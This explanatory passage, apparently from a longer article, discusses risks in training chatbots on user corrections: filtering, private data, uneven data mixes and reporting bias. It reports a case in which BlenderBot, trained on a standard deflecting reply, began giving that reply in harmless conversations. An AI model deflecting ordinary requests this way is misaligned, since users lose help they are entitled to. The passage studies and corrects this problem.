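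Such a filter removes people for being unusual, even if they are right. If most users accepted 15 June, the filter might discard a correction from Kalai himself. For facts, checking the claim against a source is safer. The company can delete a false stored correction as soon as somebody notices it, but if it has already trained the model on that correction, it may have to retrain the model to remove the effect.

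Corrections can also contain private information. Somebody who wants a chatbot to stop inventing a criminal record for them may have to send the company their real name, address or court papers. The company needs these details to check the complaint, but not to train the model. BlenderBot's users agreed not to enter personal information, and Meta also removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the conversations or researchers trained on them. Automatic removal can miss details, as OpenAI admits of its own filter. A company could avoid much of this risk by training on an invented name, with an abstention as the answer, instead of the real person's details.

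Even correct and harmless corrections can make a model worse if they make up too much of its training. BlenderBot had a filter that replaced unsafe messages with a standard reply, which said that the subject seemed sensitive and suggested another. Xu and colleagues tried to train the small version of the chatbot to do this itself, using the standard reply as the right answer in unsafe conversations. The chatbot then began to give the reply in harmless conversations too, and the share of its messages that the reward model classified as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The researchers brought the share back to 90.4% by varying the reply to fit the topic and adding harmless conversations in which it was the wrong answer. Training a model to say "I don't know" similarly needs examples in which that is the wrong answer.

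Kongsilp found signs of a related problem in the customer-service experiment. When the larger model was trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded, its score on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone support fell from 32% to 10%. About three quarters of those conversations concerned airline bookings, and none concerned phone support. With only three runs, this is weak evidence that the uneven mix was the cause.

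People report errors they can recognise, often about themselves or their own work, and rarely report a plausible mistake on an unfamiliar subject. A company that trains only on complaints will mostly teach the model about subjects that the people who complain know. It can reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of answers and adding both the errors and the correct answers to the training data.
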